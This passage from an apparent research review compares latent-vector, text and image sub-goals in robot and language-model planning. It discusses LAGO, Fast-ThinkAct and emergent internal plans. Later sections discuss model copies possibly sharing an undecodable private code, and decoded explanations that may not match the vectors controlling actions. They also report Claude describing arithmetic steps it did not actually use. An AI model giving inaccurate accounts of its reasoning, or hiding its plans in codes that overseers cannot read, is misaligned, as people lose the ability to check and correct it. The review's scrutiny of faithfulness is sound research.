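where $z_k$ is the $k$-th sub-goal, $d$ is the mean squared difference, and $\lambda$ can give nearer sub-goals more weight. When $\tau$ is very small, the large bracket is almost exactly the smallest distance between the sub-goal and any state in the sequence. A sequence therefore gets full credit for passing close to a sub-goal once. The table shows why this helps, using invented distances for two sub-goals on a path around some water.

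| Route | Distances to first sub-goal | Distances to second sub-goal | Smallest distances added | All distances added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the water | 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Straight across | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The agent tends to take the detour when it adds only the smallest distances, and the straight line into the water when it adds all of them. The effect was just as clear in Kingdom, a grid world with randomly placed walls and characters, where entering water ends the attempt. At ten steps from the goal, LAGO succeeded 70% of the time with a nearly exact minimum and never with the plain sum.

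| Steps to the goal in Kingdom | Imitation without planning | LAGO | LAGO with perfect sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| 14 | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| 18 | 1% | 8% | 39% |

LAGO needed the intermediate sub-goals. In a separate test at ten steps, it never succeeded when it predicted only the final state, but succeeded 78% of the time with five sub-goals. The last column of the table uses points on the true shortest path, so the gap between the last two columns shows how much wrong sub-goals hurt performance. With a robot arm, LAGO did worse than plain imitation at the two longest distances for moving a cube. It succeeded 29% and 11% of the time, compared with 45% and 40% for imitation, even though a hand-written rule closed LAGO's gripper.

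LAGO does plan, because it compares sequences of actions by their predicted consequences, but it doesn't compare sub-goals. It predicts only one set of sub-goals and looks for movements that fit, whereas τ0-VLA compares different subtasks. LAGO also wasn't tested against a method that uses written sub-goals. The closest comparison was with a vision-language model that scored simulated images against the instruction. That model reached 53% in Kingdom at six steps, compared with LAGO's 97%. This suggests that a predicted state is a better target than a sentence about the final goal, but a list of written steps might have done better than that sentence.

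### Are vectors faster or better than text for robots?

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, replacing about 250 tokens of a robot model's written reasoning with six vectors. A teacher model first learned to reason in text by reinforcement learning. A student model generated the six vectors, and a small language model called the verbaliser learned to turn vectors into text. Training adjusted the vectors so that the verbaliser would favour the teacher's highest-scoring reasoning for each problem over the lowest-scoring. The student also predicts five points along the gripper's path, and the executor acts on the internal activity behind those points.

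On simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, Fast-ThinkAct succeeded slightly more often than ThinkAct, which reasons in text (65.7% against 62.4%, and 26.4% against 24.7% in a harder version with randomised scenes). It was also much faster. The headline 89.3% cut in response time is measured against a ThinkAct model with 7 billion parameters, while Fast-ThinkAct has 3 billion. Compared with a ThinkAct model of the same size, it was seven times as fast, a cut of about 86%.

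Text was still important in training. The student averaged 52.8 on three question-answering tests about robot and household tasks, compared with 49.8 for its text-writing teacher, but its average fell to 48.5 when it was trained without the verbaliser. A speed advantage over written reasoning also doesn't show that the vectors are worth generating, since TacitVLA learned from text, then generated neither text nor vectors, and matched the usual design.

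Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse to control movement. "Put the cup in the sink" stays the same while the arm makes dozens of movements, so it gives little guidance about the next one. Their model generates up to two vectors before each sequence of 16 actions. To discourage the model from producing vectors that only it could use, they required a second copy of the model to predict the right actions from the same vectors.

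This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, covering roughly the last 170 training updates with the settings they used. The two copies are therefore very similar and could easily share a code that no other model can decode. A better test would pass the vectors to a model from a separate training run, as Jacob and colleagues did with written instructions.

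The model still outperformed π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the LIBERO tasks to catch memorised movements, averaging 64.0% against 58.0%. Most of the gain came from scenes in which objects had moved (39.3% against 26.8%) or the task had changed (37.1% against 24.8%). On two real robots, it improved on π0.5's average sub-task success by 40.4% and 26.3%. But when Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, they did not test a version with text in place of the vectors, so the gains may come from having any intermediate step at all.

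Vectors have a clearer advantage over pictures. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) predicts vectors for future camera images and passes them to the part of the model that generates actions. It was about 19 times as fast as a model that generates the future scene itself, with a similar success rate. On the longest tasks in randomised scenes, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for π0.5.

### Plans that networks form without being asked

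Some networks form sub-goals internally without being designed to. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes the best-known case, the "grab it" couplet mentioned earlier, in which Claude chose "rabbit" as the rhyme. Anthropic tested the word's influence by changing the model's internal activity at the break between the two lines. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme.

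Claude changed the whole line to fit the new ending, so its internal representation of the last word was guiding the words before it. This is good evidence that the model acts on a sub-goal, but weaker evidence that it compares alternatives, because "habit" may have become a candidate only after the researchers removed "rabbit".

Finding a future word inside a model does not show that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. The classifiers could predict the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, more easily in larger models. But when they copied internal activity from one run into another, only Gemma-3-27B depended on this rhyme information.

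In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The agents either moved on a grid or were simulated four-legged robots. The recordings contained no goals, rewards or labels, but simple classifiers could still identify the current sub-goal from the grid network's activity, with growing confidence as the agent moved.

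They then took control of the networks. For each sub-goal $g$, they trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activity $e$ in the middle of the network at every time step:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)}e$$

When the matrix for "go to blue" was switched on, the network walked to blue. By switching matrices in turn and leaving the rest of the network unchanged, the researchers had it complete longer sequences of locations, in orders absent from training, with a high success rate. Switching matrices worked best near the middle layers, although the sub-goal remained readable up to the last layer. This is another sign that readable information may have little influence on what the network does.

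At this stage the researchers supplied the sub-goal labels. They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate such matrices and decide when to switch, using only unlabelled recordings. The agent could then learn new tasks by trying sequences of these internal commands, in cases where ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Much of the benefit comes from having fewer possibilities to search. A task that takes 40 moves, with four choices each time, has about $10^{24}$ possible sequences of moves. If the same task is split into five sub-goals, each chosen from eight, it has only 32,768 possible sequences. However, the agent learned by acting and did not predict the results of its commands beforehand.

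### What words and vectors are each good for

Words make it easier to propose alternatives that are really different. "Open the drawer" and "turn on the tap" are plainly two options, though "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" are one. Two vectors can differ in every number and produce the same movement. LAGO's training method has a further problem. Suppose half the demonstrations pass to the left of a pond, through state $z_L$, and half to the right, through $z_R$. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is

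$$\arg\min_z\Big[\tfrac12\|z-z_L\|^2+\tfrac12\|z-z_R\|^2\Big]=\frac{z_L+z_R}{2}$$

which may describe the middle of the pond or no possible scene. A model that samples its vectors, as the metacontroller does, can avoid this averaging. But a search would still need a way to tell whether two samples were different plans.

Vectors capture physical detail better than words. "Put the cup on the table" fits thousands of positions, and a predicted state can specify one of them. This is consistent with the large gains on LIBERO-PRO when objects had moved. But a sentence can record facts that no image shows, such as whether the eggs already have salt.

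Neither words nor vectors guarantee that an agent can handle new combinations. Weir and colleagues' agent that used text did much better overall than their agent that used vectors, but it almost always failed when familiar words appeared in withheld combinations, even though words are easy to recombine. Kobayashi and colleagues' internal commands worked in new orders without any words, but every command did the same kind of thing, which was to take the agent to a coloured place. Combining the vector for "slice" with the vector for "bread" would be harder if the agent had only ever sliced tomatoes. A pretrained language model has at least already learned something about how those two words go together.

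Sub-goals written in words are easier for a person to check before approving a plan. A reader can see that "slice the bowl" is a bad idea before the robot moves, and a program can look for missing steps once the plan is translated into formal rules. To inspect a sub-goal stored as a vector, a person needs a second model to turn it into a picture or text, or has to run it in simulation and watch.

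### Does decoded text describe the plan?

Text can express an internal step fairly accurately. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal concepts in different languages. When asked in several languages for the opposite of "small", it activates a shared concept of largeness and then expresses it in the language of the question. But a model's account of its own reasoning can also describe steps it didn't take. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Internally, it had computed the approximate sum and the last digit along separate paths.

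Fast-ThinkAct's verbaliser is open to the same doubt. Write $c$ for the instruction and images, $z$ for the vectors, $a$ for the action and $w$ for the decoded text. Then

$$z\sim p(z\mid c),\qquad a\sim\pi(a\mid c,z),\qquad w\sim q(w\mid z)$$

The text comes from the same vectors as the action but doesn't influence it. Replacing "pick up the knife" with "pick up the tomato" in $w$ would leave the robot's movement unchanged, so the text fails the replacement test for faithfulness by design. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, but point out that these don't affect the robot's actions. For the same reason, a person can't correct the plan by editing the text.

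The text could still be an accurate report. Training gives some reason to hope so, because it rewards the verbaliser for using the vectors to distinguish good reasoning from bad. However, the teacher wrote the reasoning that counts as good, and the verbaliser's training never compares the text with what the robot then does. The verbaliser might learn to produce the sort of explanation a successful teacher would give, even when the student's vectors lead to a different movement.

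An experimenter could test this by changing the vectors instead of the text. Suppose a knife and a tomato are on the table. The experimenter would take the six vectors from a run in which the robot picked up the tomato and insert them into a run in which it would otherwise pick up the knife. The model would then recalculate the gripper's path from those vectors. If the gripper went to the tomato and the text named the tomato too, the text would be tracking something that controls the action. But if the text still named the knife when the gripper changed direction, the model would be guessing the text separately from the vectors that control the action.

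Pictures decoded from LAGO's sub-goals raise the same question, since a decoder can leave out details or add ones that the vector does not contain. An experimenter could test this more simply, by encoding the picture again and having the agent plan towards the result. If the agent took the same route, the picture would contain everything about the sub-goal that mattered for planning. A short sentence would usually fail this test, because one like "go around the water" fits many routes.
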